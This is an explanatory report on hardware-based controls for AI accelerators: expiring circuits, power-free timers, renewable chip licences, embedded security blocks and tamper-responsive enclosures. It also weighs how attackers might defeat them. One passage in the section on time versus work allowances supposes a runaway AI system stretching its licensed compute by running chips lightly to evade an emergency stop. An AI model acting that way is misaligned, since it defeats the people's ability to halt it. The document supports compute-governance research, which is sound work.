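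This calculation depends on the wires failing independently. But temperature, workload and differences between manufacturing batches speed up or slow down wear on all of a chip's wires together, and adding more wires does not average that out. Gupta and Kahng recognized the problem with temperature, and suggested putting the wires in a part of the chip where it is steadier, or having the chip compensate for changes in it. However, Titan's GPUs aged differently depending on their position in the same building, and accelerators sold around the world would face a much wider range of conditions.

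Gupta and Kahng had commercial aims, such as selling metered access to chips. They also expected a shorter guaranteed life to save space, citing a finding that designing circuits to last ten years made them 8.7 per cent larger on average. They offered only simple example circuits, and they thought an expiry date might be of little interest where a central server could disable the chip instead. Much of what AI governance researchers now propose would use such a server. Built-in wear would be most useful for a chip that no server can reach, such as a smuggled one, but lawful owners' chips would have to expire too, since nobody can renew a worn wire.

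Wear also depends on use rather than the date, so a chip that sits unplugged in a warehouse for two years hardly ages. That would be acceptable, perhaps desirable, if the aim were to limit how much computing a chip could do, but it would not guarantee that the chip stopped working by a particular day.

The slowing of transistors is an even worse way to time a chip's expiry. In the model Mashburn and colleagues use, the slowdown grows roughly with the sixth root of time, so half of the slowdown expected over ten years occurs in the first eight weeks. Between the end of year three and the end of year four, it grows by only about 5 per cent, and a modest change in temperature or workload could hide that difference.

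Sensors that record a chip's age have mostly been used to check whether a chip has been in service at all, because dealers sometimes sell used chips as new. Some methods need a sensor built into the chip, while others compare the chip with measurements the manufacturer took when it was new. *Silicon Dating* (2020) describes a method that needs neither and instead examines the condition of the chip's ordinary memory cells. Telling used chips from new ones could help an inspector, but enforcing a licence that expires in March would require measuring a chip's age much more precisely.

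### Hardware with a limited number of uses

Wear can also limit how many times a device is used, regardless of the date. *Lemonade from Lemons* (Deng et al., 2017) considers a phone that its owner unlocks up to 50 times a day for five years, or about 91,250 times. Each attempt to unlock it must pass through hardware that wears out after that many uses. An ordinary owner never reaches the limit, but a thief trying one password after another almost certainly wears out the hardware before finding the right one. The paper also examines a weapon-targeting system that works only a limited number of times, and one-time pads, secret keys that are each used for a single message.

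The hardware consists of microscopic mechanical switches, some of which last much longer than others. This is a problem because the designer has to guarantee the owner a minimum number of uses and hold an attacker to a maximum. One remedy is to split the secret into many shares, store each behind a different switch, and require only some of the shares to rebuild it. Suppose there are 10,000 switches and the secret needs at least 5,000 shares. When each switch has a 52 per cent chance of still working, about 5,200 will work, give or take 50, so the secret can almost certainly be rebuilt. Once the chance has dropped to 48 per cent, the secret almost certainly cannot be rebuilt.

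Such methods greatly reduced the hardware needed in the paper's models. One design, for a connection that works a limited number of times, needed about 4 billion switches without this redundancy and about 0.8 million with it. These figures depend on assumed distributions of switch lifetimes. As with Gupta and Kahng's wires, redundancy compensates only for differences between individual switches. If a whole batch were more durable than expected, every chip made from it would allow too many uses.

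An accelerator would also need a suitable event for the mechanical switches to count. An H100 can perform nearly a thousand trillion operations a second, far too many to pass through the switches one by one. The switches could count rarer events, such as power-ons, but an owner who never turned the chip off would use up only one power-on. They could also count licences, but fuses can do that exactly.

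### Timers that run without power

In 2008 Gupta and Kahng knew of no on-chip timer that could keep running while the chip was disconnected from power. Shantanu Chakrabartty's group at Washington University in St. Louis has since built one. It stores electric charge on a piece of conductor surrounded by insulation. The electrons gradually escape through the insulation by quantum tunnelling (specifically Fowler-Nordheim tunnelling), in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb over. The remaining charge shows how much time has passed, and the timer needs no battery once charged.

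The leak can be extraordinarily slow. WashU's *Quantum tunneling pushes the limits of self-powered sensors* describes a barrier less than 100 atoms thick that lets through as little as one electron a minute and can keep time for more than a year. The accuracy is also much better than that of wear:

- A test of a 16-timer array, reported in *A CMOS Timer-Injector Integrated Circuit for Self-Powered Sensing of Time-of-Occurrence*, found that it stayed within 1 per cent of an external clock over 100 hours, which is about an hour's error.
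- Rahman, Zhou and Chakrabartty (2021), in *SPoTKD*, state that a mathematical model matched the timers' behaviour for more than a year, and give the accuracy as 0.5 per cent.
- Zhou, Kondapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Desynchronization of Self-Powered FN Tunneling Timers for Trust Verification*, report reliable and repeatable operation for more than three years.

If a 0.5 per cent error applied directly to elapsed time, a three-year timer would be wrong by five or six days, compared with the six-month standard deviation in the wear example. The actual error in the date could be larger, because the 0.5 per cent describes the timer's reading, which changes more and more slowly as the charge leaks away.

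Rahman and colleagues use the timers to generate secret keys, and rely on nobody being able to rewind them. This property would suit an expiry date too, since an owner could not gain extra time by setting the clock back. But Zhou and colleagues found that temperature and radio waves change how fast the timers leak, and used this to tell whether goods such as credit cards or medicines had been through different conditions. An accelerator running at 70 to 90 °C would be a much harsher environment. A second device can cancel out some of this interference. *A self-powered analog sensor-data-logging device* uses such a pair to record movement, but it keeps the information only for hours to days.

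Outside energy can also desynchronize a timer. This is useful when the timer protects a secret key, because an attacker who probes it destroys the information. A chip with an expiry timer would have to treat a disturbed reading as expired, since otherwise its owner could benefit from disturbing the timer. But then a cooling fault or stray interference could disable a lawful owner's chip.

Even with an accurate timer, the chip would need trusted electronics to enforce the deadline and accept any extension, as it would with triggered materials.

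## How would a chip that needs a renewable licence work?

A licensing scheme relies entirely on trusted electronics, which count the chip's use and compare it with the allowance in a signed licence.

### One licence cycle

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, sets out the whole cycle:

1. The owner reads the ID number of each chip and sends the list to the authority. An email or a web form would do. The authority may also ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for.
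2. The authority decides whether this owner may go on using these chips. It can consider facts that no chip could detect, such as an inspection that found some of the owner's chips missing.
3. For each approved chip, the authority writes a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance. It signs the file with its private key and sends it back, perhaps through the manufacturer's servers.
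4. When the chip starts, it first checks that its firmware is genuine. The firmware then looks for a licence and applies four tests. The ID must match the chip's own, the licence number must be higher than any the chip has used before, the allowance must be a sensible figure (not a negative one, for instance), and the signature must be genuine.
5. The chip records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to an internal meter. It then works normally while the meter counts down.
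6. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute until someone supplies one.

The chip needs no network connection to renew its licence. Some data centres are air-gapped (kept off outside networks for security), and staff there could bring licences in on a memory stick. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international "pause button" on AI development, the authority would approve most renewals automatically but refuse some, such as those for a chip that had moved to a prohibited country.

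An owner could also load several licences in advance, so that work does not stop every time one runs out. But this delays a shutdown, because the chip keeps running until it has used them all. Petrie suggests that the authority ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing new ones. The chip could supply this proof by attestation, which means it generates a report on its own state and signs it with a private key that only it holds. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys, so anyone with the list can check which chip produced the report.

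### Time or work

The authority can define an allowance as a period of time or as an amount of work. A period of time is easier to write into a regulation, since a 30-day licence ends on a known date whatever the owner does with the chip. However, the chip needs the current date to enforce the licence, and it has no reliable way to get it. Its internal clock runs only while the power is on, and the owner could change the date on the computer it is plugged into. A separate clock would need its own battery and protection against tampering, because an owner who could stop the clock or set it back could make one licence last forever. The tunnelling timers built at Washington University run without power, but heat changes their speed.

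A counter's requirements are much easier to meet. It has to advance only while the chip is working, and a chip without power does no work, so the count stays accurate when the power is cut. It also doesn't have to be synchronized with anything outside the chip.

The drawback is that an allowance of work has no end date. A smuggler could store a fully licensed chip in a warehouse for a year and then use the whole allowance. The authority would know the maximum amount of computation the chip could still do, but not when it would happen. That may be good enough for limiting the training of large models, where the total amount of computation matters most. It suits an emergency stop less well, because a runaway AI system could make the allowance last longer by using the chip lightly.

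Petrie chose the clock cycle, one tick of the chip's internal clock, as a compromise. Every AI chip can count its cycles, and the count closely follows the time the chip has spent switched on. Most accelerators probably have several clocks, so a chip could compare them and treat a mismatch as a sign of tampering. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second would use that up in six to eight days, whether it was training a model or sitting idle.

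| Allowance measured in | If the chip is on but idle | If the chip is off | What the chip must protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Runs down | Runs down | A clock that keeps going without power |
| Clock cycles | Runs down | Does not run down | A count of cycles |
| Operations | Hardly changes | Does not run down | Counts from the circuits that do the arithmetic |

Whichever unit the authority chooses, the chip must also keep a record of the licences it has already used. Petrie's design stores this record permanently but not the countdown, so a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence. Saving the countdown would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot, which is harder to provide than memory that can only be added to.

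### The designs of 2024

RAND's offline licensing has three parts: the licence, a meter, and a "throttling action" that limits the chip when the licence runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reproduces RAND's list of the many things a meter could count, including uses of the arithmetic circuits, data moving in and out of memory, data passing between chips, and energy. Heavy traffic between chips suggests that many of them are sharing one job, as they do in a large training run, while energy and clock cycles show only how busy a chip is.

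The H100 already counts most of the quantities a licence could limit. According to Ansari, RAND noted that the chip has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power use, and that a designer would need to add logic that sets a maximum based on the licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to meter a chip but also the weakest against a hostile owner. Engineers designed the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them.

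RAND's fallback to 1 per cent of normal performance would make an expired chip easier to test and repair than a full stop would, and would reduce the harm from a lapse caused by a clerical error. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a later account of the flexible-guarantee memo's programmable compliance processor, describes a chip that would always permit a basic set of safe actions but need a current licence for everything else. An authority could also require licences only for particular activities.

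The security module that CNAS proposed would block an expired chip completely. It would also require current firmware, so whenever someone found a security flaw, owners would have to install the fix or lose the use of the chip. Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the CNAS proposal, told Federal News Network that large GPUs already contain a similar security processor. CNAS still thought existing modules needed hardening first, and wanted governments to track who owned the chips and to inspect the chips where necessary.

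CNAS also mentioned a stopgap in which manufacturers could send a firmware update with an early form of licensing to chips bound for countries where smuggling was likely. Petrie worked this idea out in detail as what he calls a minimal version of offline licensing. It uses one meter, adds no hardware, and controls only whether the chip may run at all, without identifying what the chip is computing. Petrie wanted something that would barely trouble approved owners, would make chips as hard as possible for anyone else to use, could be ready within a year, and would be easy to replace. A later chip with stronger hardware could accept licence files in the same format, so the authority would not have to change its procedures.

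The design depends on security features that the chip must already have. The table gives Petrie's list of these features and his ratings of how much each one matters. The last column combines his reading of Nvidia's public documents with Ansari's account of the H100.

| Feature | What it is for | Importance | Does the H100 have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Stops owners from loading altered firmware, or older firmware without the licence check | High | Yes |
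| Permanent memory that an owner cannot easily change | Records used licences and holds the chip's ID | High, unless the chip makes a new request at each start | Apparently, but the spare room is unknown |
| Attestation of the firmware version and licence use | Shows the authority that the chip is up to date and the owner is not hoarding licences | Medium | It has attestation, but might need extra fields |
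| Several independent meters | Makes it harder to falsify the count | Medium | It has several counters, none designed for this |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals or prevents physical changes | Medium | Petrie identifies none |

The manufacturer's signature on old firmware stays valid, so an owner could try to remove the licence check by reinstalling a version that lacks it. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores the lowest version number it will run, and that number can only go up. Nvidia's product brief lists rollback protection among the H100's features. Petrie infers from this that the chip must have some secure permanent memory to store the version number.

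### Using a licence only once

Petrie offers three ways to stop an owner from reusing a licence. In the simplest, the chip stores the number of each licence it accepts and refuses that number in future. This fails if the record is in ordinary flash memory, because an owner could restore an earlier copy of it. A safer method is to keep the record in fuses, which the chip already uses to record its firmware version. The third method uses a new nonce each time the chip starts or its licence runs out. It needs no permanent record, but it complicates the exchange because the authority has to answer each request individually.

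Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. If each licence used up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept 100 licences, which would have to last at least 18 days each on average to cover five years. With 30 spare fuses, each licence would have to last two months. Restarts would use up the fuses faster, because a chip that loses power also loses its current licence and needs another. An owner who restarted a chip every week would use up 100 fuses in less than two years.

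A fuse counter therefore gives the authority a reason to issue long licences, which make it slower to stop a chip. It would not work for the emergency scheme in which every chip needs a message each minute, because each chip would need about 2.6 million messages over five years. A chip in that scheme would have to use nonces and stay connected almost all the time.

### Refinements since then

O'Gara and colleagues' *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* draws on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It keeps Petrie's numbered licences and his preference for clock cycles, but suggests metering several quantities at once so that the readings can be checked against one another. A regulator could also change which quantities counted if AI developers found ways to train models with, say, fewer operations and more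 memory traffic. An expired chip might be throttled selectively, for example by losing most of its memory speed while keeping everything else.

Petrie stores the authority's public key in the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. O'Gara and colleagues would instead put it in memory that nobody can modify. Petrie's design lets the manufacturer send out a new key if someone steals the matching private key, but it also lets anyone able to sign firmware replace the authority's key with their own. A permanent key would prevent that substitution but make it much harder to recover from a theft.

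The workshop's participants left open what to count, how large an allowance should be, and how to check licences reliably across hundreds of thousands of chips. They also asked whether existing firmware checks, which engineers designed to protect owners from outsiders, would stop an owner from tampering with the licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates the firmware version as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance. Other designers have since moved the check into the chip's circuits or a sealed enclosure around the chip.

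### A worked example

Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 can do. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A licence for 10²¹ operations then lasts

10²¹ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The same licence would last less than 12 days if the chip ran at full speed throughout, and about 58 days at 20 per cent. An owner who wrote more efficient software would finish sooner but do no more work in total.

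Ten thousand of these licences allow 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. If an authority gave one such licence to each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre, the owner could not train a new model past 10²⁵ operations there without requesting more licences, which would give the authority a chance to ask questions first.

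This works only if the authority knows how many chips are working together. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same licences would allow 10²⁶ operations, and a training run could pass the threshold in about three days. Cutting each licence to a tenth of its size would restore the limit, but the owner would then need new licences every three days. An owner could also divide one run among several sites, each with a modest number of chips. Because each licence limits only a single chip, the authority has to use owners' reports and inspections to work out how many chips are being used together.

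Once the licences expire, RAND's 1 per cent rule would leave the 10,000 chips with the computing power of 100. Another 10²⁵ operations would take them nearly eight years instead of 29 days, so training a very large model would be impractical. The rule would also make most smuggling a waste of money. A smuggler who bought 10,000 chips at $30,000 each would have paid $300 million for computing power that 100 licensed chips could supply for $3 million.

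A hundred chips' worth of computing could still train a small model or run a large one that already exists. Throttling chips to 1 per cent is therefore a reasonable way to prevent large training runs, but shutting down a dangerous system that is already running would require the chips to stop completely.

### Intel's pay-to-unlock processors

Chip companies have already sold processors with locked features. Intel tried this with the Pentium G6950, a cheap desktop chip. Buyers could pay for a code that unlocked extra cache (small, fast memory inside the processor) and Hyper-Threading (which lets one core handle two tasks at once). The press and computer enthusiasts reacted with hostility, according to TechRadar, and Intel soon dropped the scheme.

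Intel tried again on a larger scale with Intel On Demand, the precedent that RAND cited. It covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon, Intel's main server processor. Customers could either buy a licence that permanently unlocked a feature, in the factory or after purchase, or pay for their metered use of it.

The locked features were extra circuits for particular jobs. Thomas-Krenn's *Intel On Demand* lists the bundles on sale, which covered security, communications and storage, and data analysis. The security bundle unlocked Software Guard Extensions, a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner). Other bundles unlocked circuits that speed up encryption, move data or search databases. The processor's ordinary functions worked without a licence.

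The largest cloud companies saw little sense in paying again to use parts of a chip they had already bought, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Data Streaming Accelerator*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel quietly discontinued the scheme. Intel archived the project's public code on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it, TechSpot reports. The newer Xeon 6 processors do not offer On Demand, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*.

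Some more specialized equipment still uses paid unlocking. Entrust sells hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store cryptographic keys and use them for the customer. According to Entrust's *nShield HSM licensing*, customers choose a processing speed when they buy a module and can later buy a licence that raises it. This is closer to RAND's throttle than anything Intel sold, because the licence controls the whole device's speed.

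These products show that a manufacturer can ship hardware with some of its capability locked and unlock it later with a licence. They are weaker evidence for a licence that expires, because most On Demand licences were permanent and only the metered version resembled a renewable allowance. On Demand also failed commercially, and the cloud companies that disliked it are among the biggest buyers of accelerators. Manufacturers might have a stronger motive this time because, as Petrie points out, licensing could let them sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude.

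The commercial record provides almost no evidence of how these locks would hold up against hostile owners. An Intel customer who broke the lock would have gained a few secondary features and risked a dispute with an important supplier. A smuggler has no relationship with the manufacturer to protect and would gain the entire value of the chip by breaking the lock. Rohlf (2024) criticizes the RAND and CNAS proposals, calling them conceptually very similar to the digital locks that film and music companies put on their products. CNAS had cited the iPhone's security chip as an example of hardware that has held up fairly well. Rohlf replies that a government trying to get around export controls would spend far more than anyone has spent on unlocking iPhones.

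Rohlf thinks the lock would have to be nearly perfect to be worth much in the long run, partly because the manufacturer could not easily repair chips in an adversary's hands. He focuses mainly on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. If one software flaw unlocked every chip, unlocking 10,000 of them would cost little more than unlocking the first. The cost would rise with every chip if an attacker had to use special equipment to extract a different key from each one.

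## Can the lock be built in so that removing it ruins the chip?

Two published designs are meant to make unlocking each chip a separate, expensive job. One scatters thousands of small locks among the chip's own circuits. The other seals the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that supervises it, and disables the chip if anyone breaks into the enclosure. No one has built the scattered locks, and engineers have built only parts of the sealed design.

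### Thousands of small locks

The 2024 firmware design uses a single check to determine whether the chip may run, so an attacker who gets past it unlocks the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead proposes placing thousands of "security blocks" throughout the chip. Each block controls a small piece of essential logic, such as a circuit that adds numbers or a switch that sends data left or right. If a block lacks permission, its piece of logic does not work, and the chip produces wrong results.

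Every block runs its own licence cycle, with a random 128-bit nonce and its own counter. The counter starts at zero each time the chip powers on, falls by one with each operation, and stops the block's logic when it reaches zero again. Using random nonces avoids the firmware design's shortage of fuses.

The manufacturer builds the authority's public key into the circuit, and nothing outside the block needs to be trustworthy. An ordinary controller elsewhere on the chip can pass the nonces out and the licences back in.

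The blocks would take up little room. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. But Petrie warns that fitting them in could complicate the chip's physical layout.

The paper makes another error in calculating that a random nonce will practically never repeat. Petrie multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips and two licences a day for five years, and gives the result as 36 × 10¹² licences. The correct product is 3.65 × 10¹². The printed total would be about right for 10,000 blocks per chip. The conclusion holds with either number, because the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is at most about 10⁻²⁵.

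At each renewal, a chip would send out a 16-byte nonce for every block, or 16 kilobytes for a chip with 1,000 blocks and 160 kilobytes for one with 10,000. These are small amounts, but a stream of random-looking numbers could conceal stolen data, and Petrie expects this to worry operators of air-gapped data centres. The authority would have more to do, since renewing a million chips with 1,000 blocks each twice a day would mean signing about 23,000 licences a second.

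### Does redundancy reverse the odds?

Petrie argues that an attacker would have to get past every block in his design without damaging the chip, whereas attackers of computer systems usually need to succeed only once. The transistors that check the licence sit beside those that do the useful work, so cutting out the check may destroy both. The circuits in modern accelerators are also too fine for most circuit-editing tools, although O'Gara and colleagues note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such tools are becoming cheaper and easier to get.

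Suppose an attacker can safely disable any one block 99.9 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of safely disabling all 10,000 blocks is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, so the attacker would ruin almost every chip. The 99.9 per cent is invented, since nobody has measured the real figure, but it illustrates how quickly small risks add up. The risk to each chip needs to be high because Petrie's main adversary is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That project could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, more than three times the $30,000 a chip might cost.

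The attacker may not have to disable every block. Petrie says in one place that the attacker must get past all of them, and in another that the attacker must disable a majority. The difference matters because a partly locked chip might still be useful, as chipmakers already sell accelerators with some faulty units switched off. To address this, Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every route through the chip passes several blocks.

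A bigger problem is that the blocks do not fail independently. They are copies of one circuit, so a mistake in its design affects all of them, as well as every other chip of that model. If there is a 5 per cent chance that someone finds a mistake that lets them open the blocks without physical work, the whole lock has at least a 5 per cent chance of failing, whether the chip has ten blocks or 10,000. The expiring wires that Gupta and Kahng proposed had the same limitation. Redundancy does little to protect against errors in the design or the cryptography, though it is a strong defence against an attacker who must work on each block by hand.

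Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block in each chip:

- One kind does without a random number generator. It makes each nonce from the block's ID and a permanent counter, which needs about 2,000 antifuses for daily licences over five years.
- Another replaces public-key signatures with a secret key that the block shares with the authority, because quantum computers may one day be able to forge common kinds of signature.
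- A third uses no cryptography. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen by the nonce. After 100 licences, up to half of the bits have been revealed. Petrie estimates that an attacker would then need about a year of guessing to forge a licence, which would last a month.

Each of these designs has weaknesses that the main design avoids. The counter depends on a power source outside the block, the shared key is a secret that someone might extract, and the list of bits runs out. But an attacker would have to defeat all the designs on the same chip. If four designs each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that all four had one would be 1 in 160,000.

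In practice, the four would be less independent than that. The same company would probably lay out all four with the same software, and all four would obey the same authority. Anyone who stole the authority's keys could issue valid licences without touching a chip. Petrie would divide control of the keys among several parties and use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would not unlock every batch.

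O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design from chip to chip, where performance allows. A newly discovered flaw would then affect only a fraction of the chips, though no single chip would be harder to unlock.

A faulty lock could also shut out lawful owners. Random manufacturing defects should add little risk because the blocks contain so few of the chip's transistors. A design error is more worrying because it could stop every chip of that model at once, and a firmware update cannot change the circuit. Petrie thinks chipmakers can manage this risk with the methods they already use for other components.

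Nobody appears to have built a test chip with locks spread through the processor. *WADJET* (2026) reports experiments on FPGA accelerators, whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but those experiments dealt with authorising whole jobs, which is a different problem.

### A supervisor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie's blocks control whether a chip runs, but not what it computes. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are meant to control both. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main parts. A small "guarantee processor" measures what the accelerator does and checks it against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The rules can change only if the parties named in advance approve the update.

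The version that Petrie and Aarne consider more robust adds an "interlock", a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. The guarantee processor can monitor or block this traffic, so it doesn't have to rely on the accelerator's own reports. Designers could also treat the accelerator as a black box, which would make the system easier to adapt to new accelerator models. The interlock could, for example, be the network card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Operators can already replace these cards, and Amazon uses its own as a security boundary.

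An interlock would help determine how many chips are working together, which simple licences don't do. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor encrypts its chip's outgoing data and gives the key only to the approved recipients, so no other chip can join in.

The processors can also count the work done on a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes signed "receipts" that accompany each intermediate result and record how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts gives a total for the finished model. The developer could then prove that the total was below a legal limit without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. However, a developer might do some of the computation elsewhere and bring in the results disguised as training data. This problem is unsolved, though the paper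 describes it as probably solvable.

The amount of computation needed for encryption depends on where the interlock sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, so protecting all of that traffic would take work equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Protecting its memory traffic, at 3,000 gigabytes a second, would take about 11 per cent, while the slower link to the wider network would need only 0.5 per cent. They guess that AI developers would ordinarily accept 1 to 2 per cent in extra costs, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with strong backing from the top.

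Nvidia has since shown that encryption on this scale is practical. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, according to VentureBeat. But that system is meant to protect a customer's data from outsiders, while FlexHEG has to withstand physical tampering by the chip's owner. Commercial designs still don't cover physical attacks, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of protections against the most capable attackers.

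The enclosure is the less developed part. Companies have sold tamper-responsive cases for small cryptographic devices for decades. Petrie and Aarne count four products, made by IBM and Private Machines, that have the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. An accelerator is much harder to enclose because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. A case that fits between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. A case that surrounds both must let air or liquid through but keep tools out.

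Enclosing a whole rack would be easier, but racks need repairs. In the year-long test of second-hand V100s, 0.8 per cent of the GPUs needed replacing. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 44 per cent chance of losing at least one within a year. Opening the rack to repair it would give someone an opportunity to tamper. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips from the start, just as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory.

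Sensors would monitor the enclosure for intrusion. One common method is to embed a mesh of fine conductors in the walls and measure whether its electrical properties change. Another uses radio waves. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which two antennas inside a server could detect a needle less than a millimetre thick entering the case by monitoring the signal between them. The method can be added to existing machines, but the paper is mostly about unsolved problems.

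### What happens when someone breaks in

How the enclosure should respond to tampering depends on what the owner has promised. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the owner has promised only to report past computations honestly. If the promise covers future use, the chips must stop working before the owner can remove the controls. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about being caught could open the enclosure and use the chips freely.

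Designers have several ways to disable a chip, and they differ in how much of it they leave intact.

| Response | What the attacker is left with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the chip's keys | A working processor that cannot prove its identity and, in some designs, cannot start | The owner may find another way to start it |
| Derive the key from the enclosure itself | The same, since opening the enclosure destroys the key | The key must protect something the chip cannot run without |
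| Blow fuses throughout the chip | A chip whose circuits no longer work | The chip's designer must include the fuses from the start |
| Damage the chip with high voltage, heat, chemicals or cracking | Ruined silicon | A false alarm costs the owner the whole chip |

Commercial security modules already erase their keys when they detect tampering. Deriving the key from the enclosure works like the physically unclonable functions described earlier, but uses accidental variations in the enclosure's walls. This method needs no battery to protect the chip while the power is off. However, if the key only decrypts firmware that is the same on every chip, a single employee could make the protection useless everywhere by leaking the firmware.

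Physical destruction avoids this problem. O'Gara and colleagues list heat-triggered shattering, which Pandey and Mastrangelo developed in research on transient electronics, as a possible response to tampering. In this role the material does not have to keep time, because a lapsed licence still only locks the chip and the material shatters it only if someone breaks into the enclosure.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the tamper sensors and the tamper response their own circuits, which do not accept commands from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. An authority could stop a chip by withholding a licence or an update, but it could not destroy the chip by remote command.

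Sensors also need power when the accelerator is unplugged, including during shipping, or an attacker could wait until they were off. Petrie and Aarne would add a battery. An updated version of the flexible-guarantee memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggests that losing power could set off the destruction. This would prevent that attack, but a flat battery would then ruin a lawful owner's chip.

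False alarms would be expensive too. If each enclosure raised one false alarm every 1,000 years on average, a data centre with 10,000 enclosures would have about ten false alarms a year. Each alarm could interrupt a training run involving thousands of other chips. If the response only erased keys, the manufacturer might be able to inspect the chip and return it to service. None of these sources reports a false-alarm rate for an enclosure around a working accelerator, and without that figure a destructive response would be hard to justify in a commercial data centre.

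### What FlexHEG's designers believe, and what they have built

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expresses confidence "that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but warns that early versions may need weaker security and simpler rules. Petrie and Aarne concede that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They don't know how much this would cost per device, which matters most for a lock meant to stop large-scale unlocking.

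David Dalrymple's original idea was more ambitious. He imagined a chip that enforced internationally agreed rules by itself, with no software bugs and no way to tamper with it. No authority would need to know who owned the chip or where it was. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) cites a DARPA project that ran from 2013 to 2017 as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which Dalrymple co-wrote, concludes that key parts of this vision are probably infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, for example, because the same computation may find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it or for someone who wants to exploit it. And nobody could reasonably trust the enclosure to be flawless until it had been widely used. The paper therefore predicts that early versions will need occasional inspections,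 and inspectors need a register of who has each chip and where. This gives up much of the privacy that was supposed to make the scheme acceptable to rival states. It also weakens the case for self-destruction, since regular inspections make tamper-evident enclosures more useful.

The 2024 memo predicted that a concerted effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) announced only about $4.1 million in funding, roughly a third of what DARPA awarded in four contracts for vanishing electronics. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided $2.7 million of it. The engineering firm Amodo Design was to receive $1.2 million, two projects at the company Earendil $1.3 million, and TamperSec, which makes enclosures for AI hardware, $461,000. Most of the rest was for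 universities.

Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail, which can help identify the kind of work it is doing. A team listed by PL Network has demonstrated prototypes of hardware that could enforce policies locally. TamperSec says in a job advertisement, posted on LessWrong by jonathan h, that its enclosure prevents changes to a chip at the scale of nanometres, but the advertisement gives no test results. None of these is a complete system that checks a large training run and disables the accelerator when someone breaks in.

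The US military has supported a related project. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a prototype, led by Northrop Grumman, that pairs an Nvidia GPU with a security component, which checks that the surroundings are safe before it lets the GPU process critical information. The machine's owner wants this protection to work, so the engineers do not have to defend it against the owner.

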